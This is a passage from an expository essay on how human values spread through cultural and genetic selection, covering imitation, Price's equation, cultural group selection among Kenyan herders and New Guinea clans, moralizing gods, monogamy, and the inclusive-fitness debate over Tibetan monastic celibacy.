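One is *conditioned reinforcement*, in which something neutral becomes desirable because it regularly comes before something a person or animal already wants. Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment in which rats saw a visual cue before receiving sugar water. The experimenters then gave the rats lithium chloride with the sugar water, which made them associate the sugar water with sickness. When the rats later had a lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it repeatedly. They no longer valued the sugar water, so the cue had evidently become a reward in its own right. Other experiments found that children can learn to value a cue for its own sake by watching someone else receive the prize that follows it.

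The other kind is *imitative incentive learning*, in which people infer what others want and come to want it themselves. In one study, children aged three to five received a plastic disc whenever they answered correctly. At first the discs did not improve their performance, but they did after the children watched other children receive them. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this as children adopting what they took to be their peers' goal. The study suggests that observation alone can make people care about something that previously meant nothing to them, though wanting a plastic disc is very different from having a sense of justice or vocation.

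In Rigoli and Lennon's theory, reinforcement is mainly what changes a society's values, and imitation mainly preserves them. When social conditions change, some people find that new kinds of behaviour bring rewards, and they come to value that behaviour. Most others still hold the old values, so anyone who imitates the majority will keep them too. Rigoli and Lennon give the Black Death as an example of reinforcement. It killed about a third of Europe's population, and some historians hold that the surviving peasants then had more bargaining power and began to want freedom and autonomy. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that the two forces conflicted during the early Industrial Revolution in England, when a few textile employers embraced innovation while a larger number kept to the values of the guilds. Imitation might also preserve taboos and rituals long after they have stopped bringing any reward.

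In Price's equation, reinforcement belongs mostly in the transmission term, because a person's own experience alters a value they received from others. Imitation determines how much influence each holder of a value has. If people mainly copy the majority, a new value starts at a disadvantage, even if its first holders are prestigious.

Rigoli and Lennon also argue that culture affects whom people are willing to imitate. Medieval French serfs probably copied other serfs more than they copied nobles, whom they regarded as a different kind of person. Modern societies encourage people to see one another as equals despite large differences in wealth, so people of low status may now be more willing to copy those of high status. Prestige would then have a stronger effect on which values spread than it did in the Middle Ages.

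The historical cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. Rigoli and Lennon also acknowledge an important gap, which is that researchers do not know when copying prestigious people creates new ends and when it only supplies new means. Someone who copies a celebrity's haircut, for example, may have come to like the haircut itself or may want the approval it brings. Boyd and Richerson's account of the educated professional can explain values as well as behaviour only if copying creates new ends in such cases.

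### Copying or reconstruction?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others object that talk of selection exaggerates how faithfully people copy. A learner infers another person's idea from what he does or says, and fills the gaps with what she already believes or finds natural. If most learners fill the gaps in the same way, a tradition will move towards whatever human minds find easy or attractive, no matter who has the most influence.

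That movement appears in the E_c(Δz) term of Price's equation. The corresponding term for genes is usually close to zero, because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA codes for. A steady trend towards better design in an animal's body is therefore good evidence of selection. Nettle argues that we can't infer selection from a similar trend in culture.

He demonstrates the problem with a simulation that extends his example of songs becoming simpler as singers forget parts of them. It follows 1,000 singers over 20 generations, and each learner takes songs from five singers of the previous generation. In one version, singers with complicated songs have more prestige and attract more learners, so selection favours complexity. But forgetting has a larger effect, so the songs become simpler anyway. The graph looks almost identical when selection favours simple songs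 and learners copy accurately. Similarly, if a society's values became more egalitarian over two centuries, the trend alone would not show that egalitarians had been more influential than their opponents.

Laboratory studies suggest that reconstruction can strongly shape culture. In a transmission chain, each participant hears a story and retells it to the next. Every participant has exactly one learner, so cultural fitness doesn't vary and there is no selection. Within a few generations the story often has little in common with the original, and the changes go in consistent directions. Similar experiments with rhythms and invented languages have produced features that real music and languages share. Nettle concludes that selection and transmission both shape culture, but that transmission may matter much more than the analogy with genes implies.

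Both effects can also work in the same direction. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas tested each effect separately and found that people preferred to read more disgusting stories and also made stories more disgusting when retelling them.

These experiments are weaker evidence about values than about stories. Participants in a transmission chain reproduce something after a short delay, usually with nobody to correct them. But a rule that priests may not marry is short and easy to remember, and other people will notice if a priest breaks it. Dawkins, who admitted to being on "shaky ground" about the accuracy of copying, replied instead that biologists all describe Darwin's theory in their own words yet share an essential core, and that this core is the meme. His reply handles differences of wording well but not a consistent bias, because if every learner changes an idea in the same direction,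 its core changes too.

Nettle also objects to cultural fitness itself, because the measure treats influence as running one way, from a teacher to a learner, when people often change each other's minds repeatedly. If two friends argue about politics for years and both end up with new opinions, neither is the other's cultural ancestor, and nobody can count how many "descendants" each of them has. Nettle thinks moral judgements and political preferences often develop like this. A populist policy may win many supporters when they first hear of it and lose most of them after a serious argument, so its fitness also depends on when someone counts its supporters.

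The sounds of a native language fit the model of inheritance better, since children acquire them early, without debate, and rarely change them much afterwards. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, argues that cultural cases vary so much in how closely they resemble genetic evolution that a single Darwinian theory of culture may be impossible. The case for cultural selection therefore has to be made one value at a time. It is fairly strong for a norm like priestly celibacy, which older priests teach to younger ones as a fixed rule and which parents could hardly pass on by example. It is much weaker for opinions that people work out together, since nobody can yet measure whether the people who held those opinions had more influence than others.

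## The case that values are selected for the success of groups

A value can become common because its holders impress or persuade many people. It can also become common because it helps a whole group, even if it is hard to teach and burdens those who follow it. The Turkana of northern Kenya, for example, raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 that the average raid involved 315 men, most of whom were not close relatives. Families whose sons stayed at home also benefit from a successful raid, so each man would be safest letting others fight. But a people whose men fight will take animals, pasture and wells from a people whose men run away, and its customs will spread as it expands.

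Cultural group selection counts as a selector because anthropologists can predict which norms would help a group compete, and then check whether those norms spread.

### How a costly norm can spread

*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) illustrates the process with two rules about theft. The wide rule forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows it, while the narrow rule protects only relatives. Either rule can become standard among people who learn from one another. But where the narrow rule holds, people keep losing animals to their neighbours, so their population grows more slowly, loses members to other populations or ends up copying a more successful one. An individual can't escape the thefts by adopting the wide rule alone, because his neighbours would still steal from him and might punish him for breaking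 local custom.

A norm can even spread while its followers do worse than everyone else in their own group. Suppose two villages of equal size differ in how many people follow a norm of defending the village. Everyone starts with 10 points, which stand for influence on the next generation. Each follower loses 1 point. Everyone in a village, follower or not, gains 2 points if all its members follow the norm, and proportionally less if fewer do.

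If 90 percent of one village and 10 percent of the other follow the norm, followers have 10.8 points and shirkers have 11.8 in the first village, while followers have 9.2 and shirkers have 10.2 in the second. Shirkers do better in both villages. But nine in ten followers live in the more successful village, so followers average 10.64 points across both villages while shirkers average 10.36, and the norm spreads. If the villages instead have 60 and 40 percent followers, followers average 10.04 and shirkers average 10.96, and the norm declines.

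What changed is how much the villages differ. Researchers measure this with a statistic called *F*_ST, the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. For two groups of equal size it is

*F*_ST = [½(*p*₁ − *p̄*)² + ½(*p*₂ − *p̄*)²] / [*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that hold the trait and *p̄* is their average. It is 0 if the groups are alike and 1 if everyone in one group has the trait and nobody in the other does. In the example it falls from 0.64 to 0.04. As Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, explain, Hamilton found that a trait of this kind spreads if *F*_ST is greater than its cost divided by its benefit, which here is one half. The condition has the same form as his rule for helping relatives.

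### Why migration doesn't make cultures alike

Biologists doubt that genes often spread this way because migration quickly makes neighbouring groups genetically similar. Suppose that 80 percent of one village and 20 percent of another carry a gene variant, and that a tenth of each village moves to the other every generation. The shares become 74 and 26 percent after one generation and about 53 and 47 percent after ten.

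Migration can mix groups' genes more than their norms, because migrants can adopt the norms of the group they join. Among the herders whom Handley and Mathew studied, a woman who marries according to local custom takes on her husband's clan identity. Her children inherit her genes but may grow up with only his clan's customs. Conformity also helps preserve a group's norms. If migration reduces support for a norm from 80 to 74 percent, young people who conform to the majority can bring it back to 80.

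Punishment also preserves differences between groups. Turkana men who show cowardice in a raid risk a beating and a fine from men of their own age group, and they may get less help when they need it. Running away can therefore hurt the man himself as well as his group. If the punishment is severe enough, fighting is the better choice for each man, and competition between groups no longer has to overcome an advantage for shirkers. The condition about cost and benefit then matters much less. Instead, the process depends on newcomers adopting local norms faster than migration brings in different ones.

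In ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020), Mathew concludes that culture lets groups differ, and that groups that differ can compete. But punishment can keep almost any custom in place, including a useless or harmful one. Punishment explains why neighbouring societies still honour different things, which shared drives could not explain. It does not explain why the customs that last should be good for the group.

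### How groups compete

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich lists five ways a group's success can spread its values. The most obvious is war, in which the winners kill, drive out or absorb the losers. Some groups can also outlast others without fighting, for instance because they share food in bad seasons. People may migrate to societies that offer safety or fair courts. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, have more children than others and keep them in the group. People in less successful groups may also copy more successful ones. For example, German companies pioneered industrial research laboratories and by 1900 dominated the world market for synthetic dyes, and British and American firms and governments later adopted similar methods.

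These routes do not all favor the same values. A norm of large families helps a group grow but may not make it rich enough for outsiders to imitate. Outsiders can also copy customs that had nothing to do with a group's success. Carlos Santana and colleagues (2016) point out that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, and that competition between groups may not explain which ones. Prestige or what learners find appealing may explain it instead.

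### Clans in New Guinea

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, tested whether groups disappear often enough for such selection to work. They used anthropologists' records from New Guinea, where small clans often fought. According to Turchin's *the new guinea puzzle*, they calculated that 18 percent of Mae Enga clans went extinct in a 25-year generation. Across the ethnic groups they examined, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent, with a median of 16.7 percent.

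When one of these clans was defeated and went extinct, most of its members usually scattered and joined other clans where they had relatives. Their genes survived, but any customs unique to their clan could disappear as they adopted those of their hosts. Clan extinction can therefore select among norms while doing little to select among genes.

Soltis and colleagues estimated that, at these rates, a norm that benefits groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them. That is fast enough to have mattered over the last 10,000 years, as societies grew from bands and villages into states. It is much too slow to explain values that changed within a century or two, such as attitudes to slavery or family size, unless those values spread mainly by imitation. The records also show only that clans disappeared, not that their norms caused their defeats.

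Turchin, who studies the rise of large states, adds that the scale of war matters. Although 35 percent of Mae Enga men died from causes related to war, most of the fighting was between clans within one language group. Whole language groups rarely disappeared, and New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. Turchin attributes this to the mountains and forests, which kept wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic speakers one after another replaced earlier cultures across thousands of kilometres. Violence produces strong selection among cultures only if the rivals have different norms.

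### How different are neighbours?

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring populations. They measured culture with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes. The average cultural *F*_ST across 150 pairs of neighbouring countries was 0.08, roughly ten times the genetic figure. Under Hamilton's condition, a norm could spread at an *F*_ST of 0.08 if its benefit to the group were 13 times its harm to the individual, while a gene would need a benefit more than 100 times the harm.

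This comparison makes selection among cultural groups more plausible than selection among genetic ones, but it doesn't show that it happened. Ancient tribes lacked the schools, laws and national broadcasters that make citizens of modern countries alike. The result also depends on which groups are compared. Within countries, differences between ethnic groups account for only about 1 to 2 percent of the variation in answers to the same survey.

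### Herders in Kenya

Handley and Mathew studied peoples who do compete directly. They surveyed 759 adults from nine clans of the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, who herd animals in the dry savanna of northern Kenya and fight over pasture, wells and livestock. Participants said whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms on subjects such as crime, family life and raiding. The average *F*_ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 for pairs of ethnic groups, and from 0.002 to 0.058 for pairs of clans or territorial sections within the same ethnic group.

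Nearly all the participants also judged 16 short stories in which a character could help a stranger, for example by sharing a well, or refrain from harming one. The stranger belonged to the character's own clan, to another clan of the same people or to another people. (For the Turkana, some versions named a territorial section instead.) Participants approved of cooperation less often when the stranger's group was more culturally distant. A rise in *F*_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted probability of approval.

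Handley and Mathew use this result to argue against the idea, essentially the one Yudkowsky and Soares put forward, that kindness to strangers is a misfiring of instincts that evolved among people who knew one another. If that were right, Handley and Mathew argue, people should favour those who live nearby, whom they are more likely to know. But geographic distance had no significant effect once the analysis included cultural distance.

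The test is weaker than it sounds because cultural and geographic distance had a correlation of 0.93, which makes their effects very hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that differences in raiding norms, which were less closely tied to geography, predicted cooperation best. But they gave almost everyone who judged a story about another people the same *F*_ST value, the average for all six pairs of peoples. So the result rests largely on comparing insiders with outsiders, and many theories predict that people will favour insiders. It also concerns what people approve of, which may differ from what they do.

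In one exception, the Rendille approved of helping the Samburu more often than they approved of helping another Rendille clan, although the other clan was culturally closer. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with the Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have shaped this norm by deliberating about it, which would be another way for norms to form.

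Handley and Mathew's best evidence is the content of Turkana norms. In one Turkana area, raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know how deadly it is, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other peoples while discouraging raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. Handley and Mathew argue that people choosing norms for their own benefit would have extended the protection to neighbouring peoples, and that competition between groups explains why it stops at the ethnic boundary.

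Benefits to the raiders themselves could explain part of the pattern. Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham found that among the Nyangatom, who live near the Turkana, older men who had often gone on raids in their youth had more wives and children than other men. Raiding may serve some men's genetic fitness as well as their people's success. That would explain why young men are willing to fight, but not why they spare other Turkana, whose cattle are just as valuable.

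Experiments confirm that competition between groups can change behaviour quickly. In a public goods game, players choose how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone in their group, so each player earns most by contributing nothing while others contribute. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports that cooperation rose sharply when groups competed, even though the experimenters formed new groups every round. Average earnings rose too. But no group died out and nobody copied a winning group, so the experiment did not test whether competition selects norms.

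Greater cultural difference between groups doesn't always help a beneficial norm spread. Beheim and Bell show this with models in which the value of a behaviour depends on how many others adopt it. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does the same. When groups are very different, some keep the rarer standard, and the whole population takes longer to agree on one. Similarly, if trading partners gain from having different skills, groups that each specialize in one skill miss those gains unless they mix. A high *F*_ST may thus favour courage in war but slow the spread of norms that make trade with outsiders easier. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* describes a possible parallel in neighbouring bonobo groups, which prefer different prey but still tolerate one another.

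### Gods who punish

In *Big Gods* (2013), the psychologist Ara Norenzayan argued that belief in powerful gods who punish wrongdoing helped large societies to cooperate. People who believe a god is watching may treat strangers honestly even when nobody else can see them. Societies with such beliefs could then have grown and displaced or converted others.

Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2016) tested the psychological part of this argument with 591 people from eight communities, including some in Fiji, Siberia and Tanzania. Participants divided coins privately by rolling a die, which let them cheat without anyone knowing. Those who described their god as more knowing and punishing were fairer to distant strangers of the same religion. Such fairness would help a large religious community, although people who are already fair may be more inclined to believe in a strict god.

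The historical part has been much harder to test. Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2019) used a database of 414 societies over 10,000 years to ask whether moralizing gods appeared before or after societies became large and complex. They concluded that the gods came later, usually once a society had about a million people. If so, belief in such gods could not have driven the early growth of these societies, though it might have helped hold them together afterwards.

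Bret Beheim and several colleagues found that well over half of the entries in the data had no evidence either way about moralizing gods, and that the analysis had treated those entries as evidence that the gods were absent. Early societies often left no written records, so a belief could seem to begin when writing did. The conclusion no longer held once missing evidence wasn't counted as absence. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the article in 2021.

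They then published new analyses of more detailed data, which again found that moralizing religion did not drive the growth of complex societies. The results suggested that warfare, supported by productive farming and herding, was a cause of both. Competition between groups therefore keeps an important role, but the case that belief in punishing gods was one of the norms that made groups win is weaker. The dispute also shows how much such tests depend on judgements about societies that left few records.

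### Monogamy and celibacy

About 85 percent of the societies anthropologists have recorded allowed men to have several wives (polygyny). In *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* (2012), Henrich, Boyd and Richerson ask why monogamy nevertheless became the legal rule in so much of the world. The men with the most power to make rules lost the most from this one, since a rich man could have had more children with several wives. Growing wealth inequality should have made polygyny more common.

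Henrich and colleagues begin their answer with a hypothetical community of 20 men and 20 women, in which four rich men each marry three women. Eight women remain for the other 16 men, so at least eight men stay single. They argue that unmarried men with few prospects take more risks and commit more crime. As indirect evidence they cite research on China, where the ratio of men to women rose at different rates in different provinces. A rise of 0.01 in that ratio went with an increase of about 3 percent in violent and property crime.

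Monogamy reduces the number of such men. It also gives married men less reason to save for another wife, so they may invest more in their children and work. On this account, societies that adopted monogamy became safer and more productive, and others then copied them. Japan, China, India and Nepal restricted polygyny by law between the late nineteenth century and the 1960s, although India's ban did not cover Muslims.

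Monogamy is a useful case for comparing genetic and cultural selection because it restrains an old drive. The misgeneralization account can explain contraception, but it does less to explain why powerful men would accept a rule that limits both their desires and their descendants. Henrich and colleagues expect monogamy to lower fertility, so the group's advantage would have to come from order and prosperity rather than a higher birth rate.

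However, a simpler explanation for the spread of monogamy is that poorer men may have demanded it once rulers needed their votes or military service. Poorer men outnumber rich ones, and they gain from a rule that leaves more women free to marry them. Countries may also have copied European marriage law as part of a general effort to look modern, whether or not it reduced crime. The benefits that Henrich and colleagues describe could be real without being the reason monogamy spread.

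The Shakers had a norm that won converts but couldn't sustain the group. This Christian sect, which Ann Lee led from England to America in 1774, required all members to be celibate. It grew by converting adults and taking in orphans, and had several thousand members by the mid-nineteenth century. Then converts became scarcer, and many of the children it had raised left as adults. Only a handful of Shakers remain, in a village in Maine.

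Celibacy may nevertheless have helped the Shakers at first. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) compared nineteenth-century American communes and found that religious ones lasted longer if they demanded greater sacrifices, perhaps because these kept out people with little commitment. The Catholic Church can require celibacy of its priests indefinitely because other Catholics have children, some of whom become priests. Whether celibacy helps a group succeed therefore depends on how many members must practise it and where their successors come from.

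### Objections

Some critics doubt that competition between groups is needed to explain cooperation. In a comment on Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* (2009), Nicolas Baumard points to Elinor Ostrom's Nobel-winning research on how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. She showed that organized rewards and punishments can lead even selfish people to cooperate. Baumard asks what group selection adds. It may explain which institutions survived. But if villagers agree on fishing limits because they can see that overfishing will ruin them, their foresight explains the rule, and other villages needn't have failed first.

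In *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans* (2011), Stuart West, Claire El Mouden and Andy Gardner argue that researchers often confuse how a behaviour works with why it evolved. Learning a norm of fairness, for instance, is part of how someone comes to share food, but researchers must still explain why selection favoured the genes that make such learning possible. They also argue that group selection and inclusive fitness are two ways of describing the same process, so finding selection between groups does not imply that people evolved to serve their groups.

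That argument is sound for genes but less conclusive about values, because norms can spread through learning without helping their holders' genes. El Mouden's own later work with Price's equation allows for this and leads to a cultural version of Hamilton's rule.

Steven Pinker objects to the whole analogy in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). Natural selection explains the appearance of design because blind copying errors, sorted over many generations, can produce something as intricate as an eye. But a conquering state usually grows larger without leaving many daughter states, and people deliberately designed its laws and weapons to solve problems. Pinker also thinks that soldiers fight largely because of pay, threats, reputation and manipulation, rather than a readiness to die for the group.

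Defenders of cultural group selection can accept much of this. Their models work with punishment and reputation as well as genuine self-sacrifice, and norms that people invented on purpose can still spread because some groups did better than others. But Pinker's point about design still matters. If rulers and elders foresee which laws will strengthen their society, competition between groups merely spreads good ideas that people reasoned out, and the people who devised the laws deserve most of the credit for how well they work.

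The anthropologist Robert Edgerton warned in *Sick Societies* (1992) against assuming that a long-lived custom must be good for the people who practise it. He collected cases of traditional societies that kept practices harmful to their health, happiness or survival. One would expect this if punishment can stabilize almost any norm and competition takes centuries to remove the bad ones. To show that group selection favoured a particular value, researchers would need evidence that groups differed in it, that the difference affected their success and that the value spread as a result. The studies of New Guinea, Kenya and marriage each supply only some of this evidence.

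### Has selection between cultures weakened?

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that competition between groups once shaped values but argues that it has largely stopped doing so. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and related essays, he distinguishes practices that can vary within a society, such as business methods, from norms and ideas of status that most of its members share. Thousands of firms still compete, and badly run ones go bankrupt. Shared norms can improve in a similar way only if there are many separate societies and some of them fail.

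A few centuries ago the world had many peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war regularly destroyed communities. Since then, Hanson argues, trade, schooling and mass media have merged these cultures into nations and then into something close to a single global elite culture. Wealth and peace let societies survive despite harmful norms. Conditions also change faster, and people admire activists who overturn old customs. Values therefore change quickly under weak selection, much as genes drift in a small population. Hanson sees falling fertility as the clearest sign that these changes are now harmful, and expects insular religious groups with many children to eventually replace the dominant culture.

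Hanson argues that values once served the success of groups and are now drifting away from it because selection among groups has weakened. This differs from the claim that human values misgeneralized from genetic fitness. If he is right, cultural group selection may explain the origin of many inherited values but not how they are changing now.

One reply to Hanson is that he gives too much weight to the destruction of societies. People still migrate and societies still imitate one another, and modern communications make both easier. Many people leave countries with corrupt courts for countries with reliable ones, and governments study one another's schools and economic policies. Migration and imitation can work within decades, but they favor whatever migrants and governments find attractive. That may be comfort or prestige rather than the ability to last for many generations, so this reply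 answers only part of Hanson's concern.

It is also unclear how well adapted the older cultures were. If a beneficial norm needed 500 years or more to spread among New Guinea clans, one in six of which died out each generation, most societies must have had many customs that competition had not yet tested. Accident, punishment and the interests of powerful men may have done much to shape the peasant cultures whose loss Hanson regrets.

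## The case that genes still hold cultural values in check

Cultural selection can spread values that leave their holders with fewer descendants, whether those values win over individuals or strengthen groups. But genetic selection shaped the minds with which people learn values, and it continues in every generation. The biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote in 1978 that genes hold culture on a leash, and he and Charles Lumsden developed the idea in *Genes, Mind, and Culture* (1981). They argued that people inherit leanings towards some cultural options and away from others. For example, people who grew up together as small children seldom want to marry each other, so few would adopt a custom of marriage between brothers and sisters. If a custom leaves its followers with far fewer descendants, selection should favour people who lean away from it. Lumsden and Wilson thought this could change a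 population noticeably in about 50 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

On this view, cultural selection is real, but inherited leanings affect which values can spread, and genetic selection keeps revising those leanings. The metaphor of genes holding culture on a leash leaves open how long the leash is. Richerson and Boyd accepted the metaphor in *Not by Genes Alone*, but thought that culture, the dog, was strong and clever enough to do some of the leading.

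### Why learners should resist costly values

El Mouden and colleagues used Price's equation to separate cultural fitness from genetic fitness, but they expect genetic selection to bring the two closer together. Part of their reasoning is that people alter what they learn, and that genes influence how. Suppose a preacher tells parents to love strangers' children as much as their own. Most converts may turn this into a duty to be kind to strangers' children, which is easier to feel. The preacher may then have great influence without passing on what he taught.

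The argument also depends on how people choose what to learn, including whom they trust and how readily they conform. People who resist a norm that reduces family size will leave more children than people who adopt it, and if these habits vary partly for genetic reasons, some of those children will inherit the resistance. For example, while people who held the norm of long schooling and few children influenced others to adopt it, a gene that made people less likely to adopt it would also spread.

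El Mouden and colleagues' strongest result is that genes that affect learning can reach equilibrium, where selection no longer changes them, only if cultural and genetic fitness are perfectly positively correlated. Whatever makes people more influential must then also give them more descendants, in a fixed proportion. As long as some value makes people more influential but leaves them with fewer descendants, a gene that helps people resist that value can still spread.

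A population may be far from that equilibrium, and El Mouden and colleagues qualify the result in three ways. Some values do not affect how many descendants people have, such as whether to rest on Friday or Sunday, or whether to honour poets or athletes. Genetic selection does not favour resistance to such values, so cultural selection can determine which become common.

Culture may also change faster than genes can respond. Suppose 1 percent of a population carries a gene that protects against a harmful norm, and carriers have 10 percent more children than others. If each child inherits the gene from a single parent, the gene takes about 48 generations to spread to half the population, or 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. If the advantage is only 2 percent, it takes about 5,800 years. A gene that is already fairly common needs less time, but few norms of dress, work or marriage stay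 the same for even a few centuries.

No learning rule can be perfectly precise. To reject every harmful value and accept every useful one, a child would have to know how each will affect their number of descendants decades later. Genes can produce cruder habits, such as trusting parents more than strangers. This habit would protect a child from some harmful ideas, but also lead the child to ignore strangers who know better.

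### Hamilton's rule for culture

El Mouden and colleagues also derive a cultural counterpart to Hamilton's rule. A tendency to help others spreads by cultural selection if *r*_c*b*_c > *c*_c. Here *c*_c is the cultural fitness, or influence, that the helper loses, and *b*_c is the cultural fitness that the recipient gains. Cultural relatedness, *r*_c, measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to share the helper's version of the trait.

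Cultural relatedness is closer to the relatedness in Hamilton's rule than it may seem. In the most general version of the rule, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch explains in *The philosophy of social evolution*, relatedness is a statistical association between the genes of helpers and recipients, which family trees alone do not always reveal. Two members of a missionary faith from different continents may share almost no recent ancestry and still be close cultural relatives.

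Genes and culture conflict when cultural relatedness is higher than genetic relatedness. Suppose that when someone helps a fellow believer, the helper loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 4, whether the units measure influence or offspring. If cultural relatedness is 0.6, the cultural effect is 0.6 × 4 − 1, a gain of 1.4. If genetic relatedness is 0.01, the genetic effect is 0.01 × 4 − 1, a loss of 0.96. Cultural selection therefore favours helping, while genetic selection favours people who are harder to persuade to help.

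Bell, Richerson and McElreath's survey comparison found such a gap between neighbouring countries. In *Why cultural and genetic group selection are unequal partners* (2010), Bell argues that cultural evolution is the stronger force in the rise of large cooperative societies. If El Mouden and colleagues are right, the same gap should also produce lasting genetic pressure against the kinds of cooperation that most reduce an individual's genetic fitness.

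Their example of a hero who dies for strangers shows how far genetic and cultural fitness can diverge. He loses any children he might still have had, and the people he saves are not his relatives. But if others tell his story and imitate him, his death may give his values more influence than a long life would have. Genetic selection should then favour people who praise heroes but do not imitate them when the danger is real. Heroism could then remain widely admired while very few people act on it.

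André and Morin (2011), in *Questioning the cultural evolution of altruism*, object to the claim that culture explains how people evolved to be altruistic. They define altruism strictly, as help that comes at a net fitness cost to the helper. If people learn to help in this way, their way of learning has led them to maladaptive behaviour. The cultural explanation therefore replaces the question of why people are altruistic with the question of why selection has not corrected how they learn. "Culture does not change the selective pressure on genes", they write. The blog post *The idea that meme-based altruism is just another kind of mistake* (2014) calls that statement completely mistaken and replies that the question of why selection has not corrected how people learn already has an answer.

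The statement is too broad if it covers every kind of behaviour. Dairy farming gave an advantage to genes for digesting milk in adulthood, and a tribe that beats cowards changes the consequences of running away. But if the beating makes fighting the better choice for each man, fighting is no longer altruism by André and Morin's definition. Their point holds for help that lowers the helper's fitness over a lifetime. As Birch notes, natural selection cannot favour such help unless its benefits go disproportionately to people who share the helper's genes. If the help spreads when they don't, some other process must be responsible. That could be cultural selection, but André and Morin are right that genetic selection would still oppose the help.

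### Monks and their brothers

A norm may reduce genetic fitness less than it seems to, because inclusive fitness also counts relatives. Dawkins used priestly celibacy as his example of a value that spreads without benefiting genes. In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022) tested whether celibacy raises monks' inclusive fitness through their families. They studied Amdo Tibetans who farm and herd yaks and sheep in Gansu, in western China. Until recently, many parents there sent a son to a Buddhist monastery, usually at the age of seven to ten and rarely if he was the first-born. Monks do not inherit from their parents, so a monk's brothers inherit more. The researchers surveyed 530 households in 21 villages and recorded 268 living monks.

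Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen, and about as many as men with no brothers. This suggests that monks help their brothers mainly by not competing for family property. Fathers of monks had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers. The analysis controlled for decade of birth, distance from the county capital and the number of yaks each household owned at the time of the survey.

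Micheletti and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the choice. Suppose that becoming a monk costs a boy two children and allows his full brother to have three more. Their parents are equally related to both sons, so they gain one grandchild. The boy's inclusive fitness changes by ½ × 3 − 2, a loss of half a child. Parents should therefore favour celibacy for their sons more than the sons themselves do. In the model, abstaining is not enough by itself, because an unrelated man may take the monk's place in the marriage market. The monk's brothers must gain something extra, such as his share of the land. They gain less as monks become common, because more of their rivals also have monk brothers, so only a minority of men should become monks.

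von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, dispute the findings. If two lay brothers have equal numbers of children, a family that sends one to a monastery needs the other to have twice as many, and 1.75 times is too few. They also argue that the comparison of fathers is unfair. Because first-borns rarely become monks, a man with one son or none has little chance of being a monk's father, yet the comparison group included such men. They asked for new analyses, since the public data lacked several variables. Micheletti and colleagues had withheld these because neighbours could otherwise identify many of the people in so small a community.

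In *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) ran two of the analyses that bear on these objections. The table shows their new results alongside the original ones. A ratio of 1 means that having a monk in the family makes no difference.

| Comparison | People in sample | Ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of men with a monk brother and men with only lay brothers | 934 | 1.75 | 1.39 to 2.20 |
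| The same, for first-borns with one younger brother | 134 | 1.59 | 1.12 to 2.27 |
| Grandchildren of men with and without a monk son | 2,269 | 1.15 | 1.04 to 1.27 |
| The same, for men with at least one son | 1,195 | 1.16 | 1.01 to 1.33 |
| The same, for men with at least two sons | 236 | 1.14 | 0.86 to 1.51 |

Micheletti and colleagues answer the objection about two brothers by noting that brothers who don't become monks have unequal numbers of children. First-borns had 1.08 on average and younger brothers 0.45, so a monk seems to give up less than his brother stands to gain. At those averages, a family with two sons breaks even if the elder has about 1.4 times as many children as he otherwise would. The estimated ratio is higher, at 1.59, but its interval includes values below 1.4. Younger brothers had also had less time to start families by the date of the survey, so 0.45 probably understates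 what a monk gives up.

The result for fathers of two or more sons is the fairest test of whether parents gain, but it is inconclusive. The estimate hardly changed, but with so few men the data are compatible with both a 14 percent loss of grandchildren and a 51 percent gain. Micheletti and colleagues reply that finding no difference would not refute their model, because if families already send about as many sons as is best for them, those with and without monks should do equally well. That is correct, but it means that both a gain and no difference would fit the model, and only a clear loss would count against it.

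The brothers of monks seem to have more children. Celibacy therefore reduces how many of a family's genes are passed on by much less than you would expect from counting only the monk's own children, though this doesn't prove that the family passes on more genes overall. Some of the difference may arise because families that send a son away differ from other families, since the researchers did not know how rich families were when they made the choice. The same problem affects *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality*, a seven-year study of older Amdo Tibetans, which found lower death rates among those with a monk in the household.

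### Celibacy elsewhere

The Tibetan study concerns boys whose parents chose celibacy for them and whose brothers inherited property. It is weak evidence about adults who take vows against their parents' wishes. The Shakers fit its explanation even less well, because they required every member to be celibate, so one member's celibacy could not help another have more children.

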